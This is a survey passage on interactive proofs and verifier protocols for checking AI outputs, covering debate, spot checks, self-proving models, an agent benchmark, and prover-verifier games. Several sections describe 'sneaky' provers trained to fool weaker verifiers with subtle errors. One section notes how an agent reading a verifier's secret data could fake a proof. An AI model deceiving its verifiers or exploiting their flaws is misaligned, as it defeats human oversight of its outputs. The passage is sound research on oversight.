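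A mathematical proof, by contrast, needs every step to be correct. Suppose Alice honestly presents a sound proof with 1,000 steps, and Bob dishonestly gives each step a 99.5% chance of being right. If he treats the steps as independent, the chance that they are all right is less than 1% (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). Bob has then rejected a true theorem, although his figures are consistent and he is wrong about each step by only half a percentage point. In her comment, Barnes notes that the stability condition rules out any proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

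Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, dishonest behaviour still brings no advantage, but an honest prover may be unable to win acceptance for a true theorem. Detecting smaller errors makes training harder, because catching an error of ε requires the reward to grow by a factor of at least 1/ε from one round to the next. For ε = 0.001, each round counts at least 1,000 times as much as the one before.

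These guarantees apply once both models have learned to play as well as they can, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave designing a training method to future work. Irving adds in the discussion that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### A single prover with spot checks

Chen and colleagues return to a single prover and look for restrictions that avoid the impossibility result. Their main restriction is robustness. A computation that consults an oracle is *ε-robust* if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output. For example, a poll of 10,000 experts is 1%-robust if changing up to 100 answers would never reverse the result.

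Their simplest protocol for this case relies on cryptography and is sound against provers that run in polynomial time:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of this list, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. The prover shows that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed output. This uses Joe Kilian's protocol from 1992, and the verifier doesn't have to read the list.
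3. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries and asks the prover to reveal them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and accepts only if all the answers match.

If at most a fraction ε of the answers are false, robustness ensures that the output is still right. If more are false, the spot checks miss them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is always below 14%. With ε = 1%, the verifier needs 200 judgements, whether the full computation uses 10,000 or a million.

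Chen and colleagues state a soundness error of 1/2 for this protocol, which allows for the small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. Ten runs in sequence would reduce the error to less than 0.1% and require 2,000 judgements.

### Fixing the prover's answers without cryptography

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. These protocols use an *interactive proof of proximity*, which, like the PCP of proximity, has to reject only inputs that are far from any valid one. Here the input is the list of questions and answers, and the verifier reads only a few of its entries.

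Such a proof assumes that the list is already written where the verifier can read it. Here the verifier has to ask the prover for each entry, and the prover may lie. The verifier can check an answer by asking the oracle the same question, but it must also check that the question arises in the computation.

A second interactive proof can check the prover's list of answers when every question is known from the start. This is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because many slightly different lists may be close enough to the truth to pass, and the prover could choose among them after seeing which entries the verifier requests.

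The prover must therefore first send a *checksum* of the answers, a set of numbers calculated from the whole list. Suppose the true answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the checksum consists of their sum and a weighted sum, in which the first answer counts once, the second twice, and so on. The prover can falsify a single answer in four ways.

| List | Sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 (true) | 3 | 8 |
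| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum alone would still let the prover use three of the false lists, but the two numbers together identify a single list. The prover can still send the checksum of a false list, but it must then use that list in every later check. Chen and colleagues use a larger checksum of the same kind, based on error-correcting codes, which can tell apart all lists that differ from the right one in few enough places.

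The questions form levels, and each level depends only on answers from the levels below it. The verifier starts with the final output and works down, using a separate proof of proximity for each level. The questions at the bottom level depend only on the original input, so an ordinary interactive proof can check them.

### How many questions the verifier asks

Chen and colleagues give these oracle query counts for their four protocols. In the first two rows, the soundness error is 2^(−σ), so σ = 10 means an error of about one in a thousand.

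| Setting | Sound against | Oracle queries |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known in advance | every prover | proportional to σ/ε |
| Robust, questions in d levels | every prover | roughly σd/ε |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | polynomial-time provers | proportional to 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | polynomial-time provers | 1 |

None of these figures grows in direct proportion to the number of judgements in the full computation. But in the first two protocols, the verifier's other work grows with ε times that number. The cryptographic version avoids this growth.

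The last row assumes, instead of robustness, that the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial, which the verifier can evaluate at any point of a large field. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes the questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point u and checks with a single query that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u). If F is wrong anywhere, it disagrees with the correct polynomial at almost every point, just as in sumcheck.

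Chen and colleagues suggest a database as an example, because any database can be extended to a polynomial. But someone has to supply the value at u, which can depend on every entry, as it did in the four-step example, where the value at (2,3) was 2a − 3b − 4c + 6d. The single query takes little work only if a trusted party has already computed that value. A human referee still can't answer a question about step (2,3), so this protocol doesn't help with informal proofs.

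### Is a mathematical proof robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that changes with a few of their answers would mean little. The assumption is reasonable for an opinion poll or an overall grade based on many separate assessments, but not for a proof in which one false lemma leaves the theorem unproved.

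With 1,000 steps, changing the verdict on a single step can change the result, so the computation is ε-robust only for ε below 1/1,000. The protocol would then require more than 2,000 spot checks, over twice the number of steps. Even a better protocol would not need far fewer checks, because a single prover failed on this same example earlier.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. This helps against scattered mistakes, but much less against a prover that can choose where to lie. If five referees judge each of the 1,000 steps, they give 5,000 verdicts, and the prover has to falsify only three of them, or 0.06%, to hide one bad step. That is a smaller fraction than with one referee per step, so the protocol would need more spot checks, over 3,300 of them.

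Asking for several different proofs of the same theorem doesn't save work either. Suppose a prover offers ten proofs of a false theorem, with 100 steps each. Each proof must contain an error, so at least 10 of the 1,000 steps are bad. A verifier that checks 200 steps at random, with repeats allowed, misses every bad step up to 13% of the time. Reading one proof in full takes only 100 judgements and is certain to find an error, provided the referee is reliable.

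It would help to be able to rewrite a proof so that one error shows up in many places. Probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) do this, but only for proofs that a computer can already check. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the intuition about redundancy into a theorem, and which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

Debate doesn't require robustness, and it needs only one judgement for a proof with one bad step. The opponent must be able to find that step, which may be easier in mathematics than elsewhere. Barnes observes that debaters sometimes have high-level concepts that let them see quickly whether a proposed lemma is true. They can then tell which branch of an argument to attack without searching all of it.

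### When the referees are wrong

All these protocols treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. They establish what the computation would output if somebody collected every human judgement, but that output may be false.

A robust computation can tolerate some wrong answers, but the referees' own errors count toward that limit. Suppose the output stays right as long as no more than 1% of the answers are wrong, and the referees would misjudge 0.6% of the questions. The prover's list may then differ from the referees' answers in at most 0.4% of places, so the verifier needs 500 spot checks rather than 200. If the referees misjudge more than 1%, spot checks no longer guarantee a correct output, however many the verifier makes.

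Debate has no such allowance when the result depends on a single judgement. If the opposing prover points to the bad step and the referee mistakenly approves it, the false theorem stands. Errors may also be systematic. One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always judged negative-sounding claims to be improbable. Irving replied that a systematic bias can spoil the underlying computation before the debate protocol comes into play. Some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, but he called the general problem a big issue that needs more work.

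## Experiments in which an exact algorithm questions the model

An exact verifier needs no referee, and its proved soundness error is the same whether the prover is a person, a conventional program or a language model. Completeness may not hold for a trained model, because the model may be unable to do what the honest prover does. Experiments with exact verifiers therefore mostly measure how often a model can prove true statements.

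### Self-proving models

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained models to answer a question and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. A model's *verifiability* is the probability that it convinces the verifier of its answer to a question drawn at random from a given distribution. A model is *β-self-proving* if its verifiability is at least β.

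If a model convinces the verifier with probability β and the soundness error is s, the model must answer correctly with probability at least β − s. For example, a model that convinces a verifier of 96% of its answers, when the soundness error is 1%, must be right at least 95% of the time.

Verifiability is an average over questions, so it may fall if their source changes. A model that struggles with unfamiliar questions will prove a smaller share of its answers, but the soundness error stays the same.

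### A certificate for the greatest common divisor

The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. For 212 and 159 it is 53. To prove this, the model supplies two whole numbers, z₀ and z₁, such that

212z₀ + 159z₁ = 53.

Here 1 and −1 work, because 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 53 divides both numbers (212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53).

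Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. If a prover claims 51, it fails the division check because 51 does not divide 212. If it claims 1, it passes that check but cannot find z₀ and z₁ such that 212z₀ + 159z₁ = 1, because the sum is always a multiple of 53. No false answer can pass, so the soundness error is zero.

This verifier asks no questions and uses no randomness. It could also find the divisor itself with Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders, although that takes more computation. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn to supply proofs, not whether questioning helps.

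### Three ways to train the model

In *transcript learning*, an honest prover produces exchanges that the verifier accepts, and the model then learns to predict the prover's part of each exchange. For the greatest common divisor, the honest prover is an ordinary program that runs the extended Euclidean algorithm.

For harder problems, there may be no honest prover that is fast enough. Amit and colleagues suggest working backwards from the proof to the question. Suppose the model must prove facts about a prime number p by giving the factors of p − 1, which are hard to find when p is large. A developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 43, which is prime. However, the model may learn patterns in how the developer built the examples instead of a general skill.

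*Annotated transcript learning* adds intermediate steps to the examples. For 46 and 39, the greatest common divisor is 1 and the coefficients are −11 and 13, since −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. Euclid's algorithm finds these values through the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1. The model learns to write out some of these steps before the coefficients, and a simple program removes them before the proof goes to the verifier.

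*Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* doesn't need an honest prover. The model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces only the attempts that the verifier accepts. The method must start with a model that can already prove some of its answers, because otherwise there would be no accepted attempts to reinforce.

Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning works under certain assumptions. One is that the probability of reproducing the honest prover's messages is a concave function of the model's parameters, which does not hold for neural networks in general. Their bound on the number of examples needed grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages. They leave a similar theorem for verifier feedback to future work.

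### How many answers the model could prove

The model was small, with 6.3 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers tested it on 1,000 pairs of numbers up to 10,000 that it had not seen in training.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
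| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After transcript learning, the model gave the right answer without a valid proof for about 385 of the 1,000 pairs. A user who trusted only proved answers would have had to discard these correct answers.

Training with verifier feedback raised the share of proved answers but took more than a month on one graphics processor, while training runs with annotations took about 75 minutes each. The models trained with annotations did more than copy out Euclid's algorithm. When the researchers cut the annotations off after a fixed number of steps, the models still proved more answers than those steps could account for.

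The researchers wrote the numbers in base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, because earlier work had found that small models compute common divisors better in bases with several prime factors. The choice of base doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but the model also found valid proofs more often in such bases, though only by a few percentage points.

### What followed

These experiments date from May 2024. The work appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025).

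One of its authors described later developments in a lecture at MIT, *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026). In November 2024, other researchers used a version of verifier feedback to train Tülu 3, a much larger language model, and groups working on medical reasoning and robotics later adopted the approach. But Paradise notes that the verifiers in this later work have "rarely been provably sound". His slides also give 96.7% for annotated transcripts, slightly higher than the figure in the paper.

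He lists several open problems. One is to train a single model that can satisfy many verifiers, since each self-proving model so far has learned to satisfy only one, for one kind of question. Another is what happens when a verifier used in training is sound only on average. The guarantee might be weaker but still useful, or the model might learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

### A benchmark of interactive proofs

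In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models on a wider range of claims. Their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 tasks from 15 families of problems. The prover is an *agent*, a language model with software that lets it write and run code. It has ten minutes and one attempt to prove a true claim to a fixed verifier. The ten minutes include reading the instructions and waiting for the verifier.

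The tasks fall into three tiers:

- Tier 1 has 36 tasks in which the agent submits one written certificate, such as a list of sets that together cover every required item within a budget.
- Tier 2 has 40 tasks in which the agent must take part in an interactive proof.
- Tier 3 has 24 tasks that use existing proof checkers: Lean for mathematics, Dafny for computer programs, and DRAT for proofs that a logical formula has no solution.

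Tier 2 covers six kinds of claim, each with a proved soundness error below 2⁻²³, or about one in 8 million.

| Claim | How the agent proves it | Soundness error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks differ in more than their labels | Says which network each of 24 shuffled copies came from | 2⁻²⁴ |
| A polynomial has a stated sum over inputs of zeros and ones | Sumcheck | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| A layered circuit has a stated output | Sumcheck, one layer at a time | 2⁻⁴⁹ |
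| A circuit has at least a stated number of different outputs | Finds outputs that match random conditions | e⁻¹⁶ |
| A logical formula with "for all" and "there exists" is true | Shamir's extension of sumcheck | 2⁻⁴⁹ |
| A route through a network visits every point once | Commits to a hidden message, then reveals what the verifier asks for | 2⁻²⁴ |

The sumcheck tasks have up to 400 rounds, and the polynomials the agent sends have degree at most 5. The field has 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, so the total error is at most 2,000/(2⁶¹ − 1).

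The test of a circuit's outputs is the only one that can reject an honest prover by chance. It consists of 128 parallel runs, and the agent must succeed in at least 64. By Hoeffding's inequality, the stated soundness bound of e⁻¹⁶ would follow if a false claim passed each run at most 25% of the time. If a true claim passed each run at least 80% of the time, the chance of wrongly rejecting it would be below one in 10 billion, the same bound that Shu and colleagues state. The verifier's random choices are therefore almost never the reason an agent fails a Tier 2 task.

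### An example with two networks

One task uses two networks, a *prism* and a *Möbius ladder*. The prism has two rings, each with the same odd number of points, and every point is also joined to its counterpart in the other ring. The Möbius ladder is a single ring with as many points as the whole prism, and every point is also joined to the one directly opposite. Both networks have between 1,402 and 2,002 points, and every point has three neighbours, so counting points or connections won't tell them apart.

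The Möbius ladder can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ, but the prism cannot. Alternating the colours around the Möbius ladder's ring works because opposite points, which are joined, are an odd number of steps apart. The prism can't be coloured this way because each of its rings has an odd number of points. An agent that notices this difference can write a short program to identify all 24 shuffled copies, while one that finds no difference can only guess, with about a 1 in 17 million chance of getting all 24 right.

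The soundness proof assumes that the agent can't see which network the verifier shuffled. Because the verifier runs as a local service, this assumption holds only if its private data is kept from the agent. The instructions forbid the agent to look outside its own folder, and any breach disqualifies the attempt. An agent that read the secret choices undetected could "prove" that two identical networks differ.

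### Which claims the benchmark includes

A separate AI agent built each task by searching the literature for special structure that makes a normally hard problem solvable, and it withheld that structure from the agents under test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then had to complete the task within ten minutes when given the structure and a reference solution, and at least one weaker model had to fail without this help. People reviewed the tasks that passed both checks.

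The tasks were selected to be possible but difficult, so the success rates do not estimate the share of ordinary mathematical claims that a model could prove. The selection may also favour GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the models later tested.

Every claim in the benchmark is true, so the scores measure only completeness. The evidence for soundness consists of mathematical proofs and a check that the verifiers rejected some invalid submissions. The bounds from those proofs apply to the programs only if the code correctly implements the protocols.

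### How often the agents succeeded

Shu and colleagues tested ten models in 11 agents, since they ran one model with two different sets of software.

| Model | Software | Tier 1 (of 36) | Tier 2 (of 40) | Tier 3 (of 24) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Codex | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | Claude Code | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | Claude Code | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
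| GPT-5.6-Terra | Codex | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek Harness | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Codex | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Codex | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Codex | 18 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 | Codex | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Codex | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | Codex | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

On the interactive tasks, the best agent passed 60% and the worst 7.5%. The gap was wider on Tier 3, at 79% versus 12.5%. Small differences in the table mean little, since GPT-5.6-Sol passed an average of 21 Tier 2 tasks over three separate runs, compared with 24 in the table. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12 with one set of software and 7 with the other, so the scores depend on the software as well as the model.

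Agents that did well on the first two tiers also tended to do well with Lean, Dafny and DRAT (rank correlation 0.83). But there were only 11 agents, and the correlation may mostly reflect that some models are better at everything.

### Why the agents failed

Shu and colleagues examined the Tier 2 failures of two models. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 16 tasks. It lacked an adequate method in eight, and in the other eight it had a broadly correct method but did not complete the proof. GPT-5.6-Terra failed 31 tasks and lacked an adequate method in 24.

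In many failed attempts, the agent also made protocol errors, such as sending badly formed messages or losing track of the exchange. These errors occurred in 7 of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures and 18 of GPT-5.6-Terra's. In the theory, an honest prover never makes such errors, but in these experiments a single error can end the attempt, even if the agent knows how to prove the claim.

Practical advice in the prompt, to record the verifier's messages and leave time for the final submission, raised the number of Tier 2 tasks GPT-5.6-Terra passed from 9 to 14. With general mathematical hints, it had a workable method more often but still passed 9. When the prompt explained how each problem had been built and suggested a strategy, it passed 22. Much of what the model lacked was knowledge of the hidden structure, which the author of a new mathematical claim may not have either.

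Being able to run code mattered even more. On 18 Tier 1 tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol passed 12 with its usual tools and 2 without them, while GPT-5.6-Terra passed 10 with them and 2 without. The agents succeeded on these tasks mainly by writing a conventional program to find the certificate.

A further experiment tested whether practice on the first two tiers helps with existing proof checkers. A model wrote a study guide based on earlier attempts, and a fresh copy or another model read it before trying 48 Tier 3 tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra passed 36% of the tasks with a guide written without access to any attempts, 43% with a guide based on its own attempts, and 51% with one based on GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. GPT-5.6-Sol's own improvement, from 65% to 73%, is less certain because its results varied by several points between runs. On two outside benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of about 1 percentage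 point to a gain of 5.

### When the prover is conventional software

Programmers can also write the honest prover's strategy directly into software. The protocol by Czerner and colleagues does this for *resolution refutations*, which show that a logical formula has no solution. A refutation combines the formula's conditions until they contradict each other. For example, "x or y" and "not x, or y" together imply y, which contradicts the condition "not y". Real refutations can be extremely long. The protocol reduces the verifier's work but has a prover overhead of about 150 times.

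The model checker iSMC also uses conventional software as the prover. A model checker tests whether a system, such as an electronic circuit, can ever break a stated rule.

If such software correctly implements the honest prover, it can defend every true claim within its time and memory limits. Its users mainly have to decide whether faster checking is worth the extra computation. Users of a language model also have to find out whether it can produce the proof at all, which can vary from one claim to the next.

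### What a rejection tells the user

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an agent can prove 60% of true claims, as GPT-5.6-Sol did in its best Tier 2 result. If a verifier with a soundness error of 2⁻²³ accepts, the claim has about a one in 5 million chance of being false. If it rejects, the claim still has a 29% chance of being true. For an agent that proves only 22.5% of true claims, like GPT-5.6-Terra, that chance is 44%, so a rejection barely lowers it from the initial 50%.

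Shu and colleagues propose asking the agent to prove both the claim and its opposite in separate sessions. For the two networks, the opposite claim is that they are the same apart from their labels. The agent can prove this by matching up their points. If the verifier accepts exactly one claim, that claim is almost certainly true. In principle this works for every claim in PSPACE, because its opposite is also in PSPACE and so has an interactive proof.

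This would also let a benchmark include questions whose answers nobody knows. One example is whether a network of 99 points exists in which any two joined points have exactly one common neighbour and any two unjoined points have exactly two. The scores above don't use this method. An agent that could settle the question would give the user a proof that a fixed algorithm had checked. If the agent failed in both sessions, the user would learn nothing about whether the network exists.

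## Experiments in which a language model does the questioning

When nobody can express a claim as a computation, a learned verifier has to ask the questions. Its measured error rate depends on which provers researchers test it against. A verifier tested only against honest provers may have a low error rate and still accept almost anything from a dishonest one, so several of these studies train a prover to deceive.

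### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up a game between two neural networks. The verifier earns a reward for correctly answering a yes-or-no question, and the prover earns one when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

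In one example, the question is whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. The trained prover sends the coordinates of a plus sign, and the verifier checks that spot. If the picture has no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of whatever looks most like one, and the verifier rejects it.

Without the competition, the two networks could settle on a private code. A prover rewarded for the verifier's right answers could work out the answer itself and send 1 for yes and 0 for no. The verifier would be right every time in training, but any dishonest prover could fool it by sending 1. In experiments on two small algorithmic tasks, Anil and colleagues found that verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, while those trained in the game remained reliable even when the researchers froze them and optimised the prover's messages to fool them.

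The result also depends on who settles on a strategy first:

- If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can simply fix on the right answer and ignore the prover. It learns no general way to check proofs.
- If the prover chooses first, the verifier can adapt to whatever the messages reveal. The prover's best strategy is then to reveal nothing.
- If both choose at the same time, a good proof system is stable, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores every message. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone.
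- If the verifier chooses first and sees the problem afterwards, every stable outcome is a complete and sound proof system. The prover does best by supplying real proofs wherever they exist.

The last result assumes that such a proof system exists and that both players use the best available strategy, which trained neural networks only approximate.

### School mathematics and the cost of clear solutions

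In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family in a version of the game. The prover wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller verifier scored how likely each was to be correct. As in the 2021 game, the verifier asked no questions.

One prover model played two roles, depending on its prompt. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones using problems with known answers. In each round, the researchers trained a verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, then trained a new prover against it.

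Verifiers much smaller than the prover became harder to fool over successive rounds. The researchers attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers, using three different reward schemes. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier whose initial training used a hundredth of the prover's computation. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the computation remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself.

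The researchers also tested whether people could follow the solutions, giving contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. When the prover had trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *prover verifier games improve legibility*, evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

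After training in the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as before, and more of them were correct. But it solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

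The game also made the sneaky prover's errors more subtle, and the contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. The method needs training problems with known answers. The researchers tested it on only one set of fairly easy problems, so the results don't show whether a verifier trained this way could check a new theorem.

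### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the legibility tax arose because the model used the same text to work out its answer and to justify it. A style that is easy to check may not be the best one for solving problems. They suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn its reasoning into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee built such a system, which they call a *decoupled* prover-verifier game. They first train a solver only for correct answers, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for the verifier. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role, but in its sneaky role it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

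If the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer. The training reward accounts for this by giving a positive reward to a translation that is more convincing than average only if the solver's answer was right. Kim and Lee prove that, when the verifier chooses first, the stable outcomes of their game are exactly those in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

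The experiments used small, old models on school mathematics, with a test set of 1,024 problems. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, was the solver and translator, and Qwen2, with 1.5 billion, was the verifier.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The decoupled game recovered nearly all of the 35 percentage points that the ordinary game lost. The design almost guarantees this, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The recovery doesn't show that the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator did need more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge the translations, and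 about 43% of the translated answers were wrong.

The ordinary game may also have done unusually badly here because its prover had no space to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the loss.

### Learning which questions to ask

In these games the prover sends one message and the verifier reacts. Hammond and Adam-Day compared them with games in which the verifier also learns to ask questions. Their *neural interactive proof* has one prover and several rounds. A second version adds another prover that has the same goal but cannot see the first prover's conversation.

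| Protocol | Provers | Verifier asks questions? | Claims covered in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, as in the 2021 game | 1 | no | those with a short written proof |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2, competing | no | the same, with a verifier that can toss coins |
| Debate | 2, on opposite sides | yes | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | yes | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | 2, on the same side | yes | NEXP |

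The last column describes ideal players. To test trained players, the researchers first used pairs of small networks, most with about ten points, and asked whether the networks in each pair were the same apart from their labels. They limited the verifier so it could not solve every case alone.

With a neural interactive proof, the verifier learned to identify matching pairs almost perfectly. Debate, the one-message game and the multi-prover version brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the simplicity of the task. A verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the corresponding point in the other. This method is impossible if the verifier can't ask questions, and it is harder to learn with two provers. The verifier could in principle ignore the second prover, so the multi-prover version failed because of training.

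In their second experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a short Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug that GPT-4o-mini had inserted, typically by changing about seven characters. The provers argued for their assigned verdict whether or not it was correct. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained each model on the conversations in which it had earned a reward.

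Every protocol did better than a verifier trained to judge the programs without a prover. The neural interactive proof and the multi-prover version gained the most accuracy, around 11%. The second prover added little to average accuracy, but when the researchers tested each program ten times, the multi-prover version had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged every time.

In these repeated runs, the trained solitary verifier tended to be either nearly always right or nearly always wrong about a given program, so asking it again would have changed little. The verifier's results on a given program remained more varied under most of the questioning protocols, so repetition could help there.

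The advantage of questioning depended partly on how the researchers trained the verifiers. The solitary verifier and the one in debates had learned to reject too often, because they already rejected most programs and the training data included only their correct verdicts. In debate, the prover arguing for rejection also had an easier task, since it needed to find only one bug while its opponent had to defend every line. When the researchers trained the verifiers partly on the true verdicts instead of the verifiers' own guesses, the solitary verifier became much more accurate, but the average accuracy of the questioning protocols changed little. Part of the original 11% advantage therefore came from a badly trained baseline. The new training also reduced blind spots in every protocol, especially debate.

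### Accept, reject or challenge

Sedoc and colleagues tested questioning with commercial language models, without training them further. Their method, *prover-verifier deliberation*, is meant to sort answers to multiple-choice questions into those a user can rely on and those that need another check.

1. The prover chooses an answer and gives a one-sentence reason, three to five separate claims that support it, and a short explanation.
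2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds weakest.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends that claim in more detail. It may also change its answer.
4. The verifier decides again. If it still hasn't accepted or rejected after 12 turns, the attempt counts as a rejection.

An answer counts as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The system withholds other answers or sends them for further checking.

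The standard prompt tells the verifier to avoid unnecessary challenges. A stricter version tells it to challenge by default and to accept only when it is highly confident that the reasoning is airtight. This version also requires at least one challenge before the verifier can accept.

One conversation concerned a test kit for a retrovirus, which carries its genes as RNA. The prover said that laboratories must convert RNA into DNA before sequencing it. The verifier objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. The prover fell back on the weaker claim that conversion is the standard, validated method, and the verifier accepted. The result counted as high-confidence because the chosen answer had stayed the same, even though the prover had weakened one of the claims supporting it. This may be harmless in a multiple-choice test, but a proof can fail when one of its lemmas has to be weakened.

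### Questioning compared with majority voting

The main test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in chemistry, physics and biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 the verifier. Sedoc and colleagues compared this pair with simpler ways of using Sonnet, each with its own sign of confidence. One was majority voting, in which Sonnet answered each question eight times and unanimous agreement was the sign of confidence.

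| Method | Model calls per question | Questions answered with confidence | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call playing both roles | 1 | 63% | 83.9% |
| Repeated self-criticism, answer unchanged | about 2.5 | 93% | 82.6% |
| Deliberation, standard | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% |
| Deliberation, strict | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% |
| Majority voting, unanimous | 8 | 72% | 91.5% |
| Debate among three copies, all agreeing | 9 | 95% | 85.7% |

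The fairest comparison is between strict deliberation, which used six calls, and majority voting, which used eight. Voting answered more questions with confidence and got 12 of them wrong, compared with 13 for strict deliberation. It also gave the right answer to 83.3% of all 198 questions, compared with 79.8% for strict deliberation. The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, since about half the calls in deliberation went to the smaller model. Sedoc and colleagues ran voting only with eight samples, so they did not compare the methods at equal compute.

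Standard deliberation uses less compute than voting, but much of its accuracy may come from asking the model to set out its claims. A single call in which Sonnet played both roles was almost as accurate on the answers it accepted, though it accepted fewer answers. When the researchers did not require this version to challenge at least once, it always accepted its own answer.

Questioning was more useful as an addition to voting. Strict deliberation withheld eight of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight votes agreed. On the 107 questions where both methods were confident, 96.3% of the answers were right, but those questions made up only 54% of the test. A model can consistently repeat an answer that rests on a bad argument, and a verifier that reads the argument may detect the flaw.

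With other models, the accepted answers were more accurate. When GPT-5.4-mini questioned GPT-5.4, 97.6% of the accepted answers were correct, but the verifier accepted only 43% of answers. In chemistry it accepted 16%, about 15 answers, all correct. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a weaker verifier can do well in chemistry because it can spot a broken step in a derivation without knowing the answer.

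### Subjects the verifier does not know

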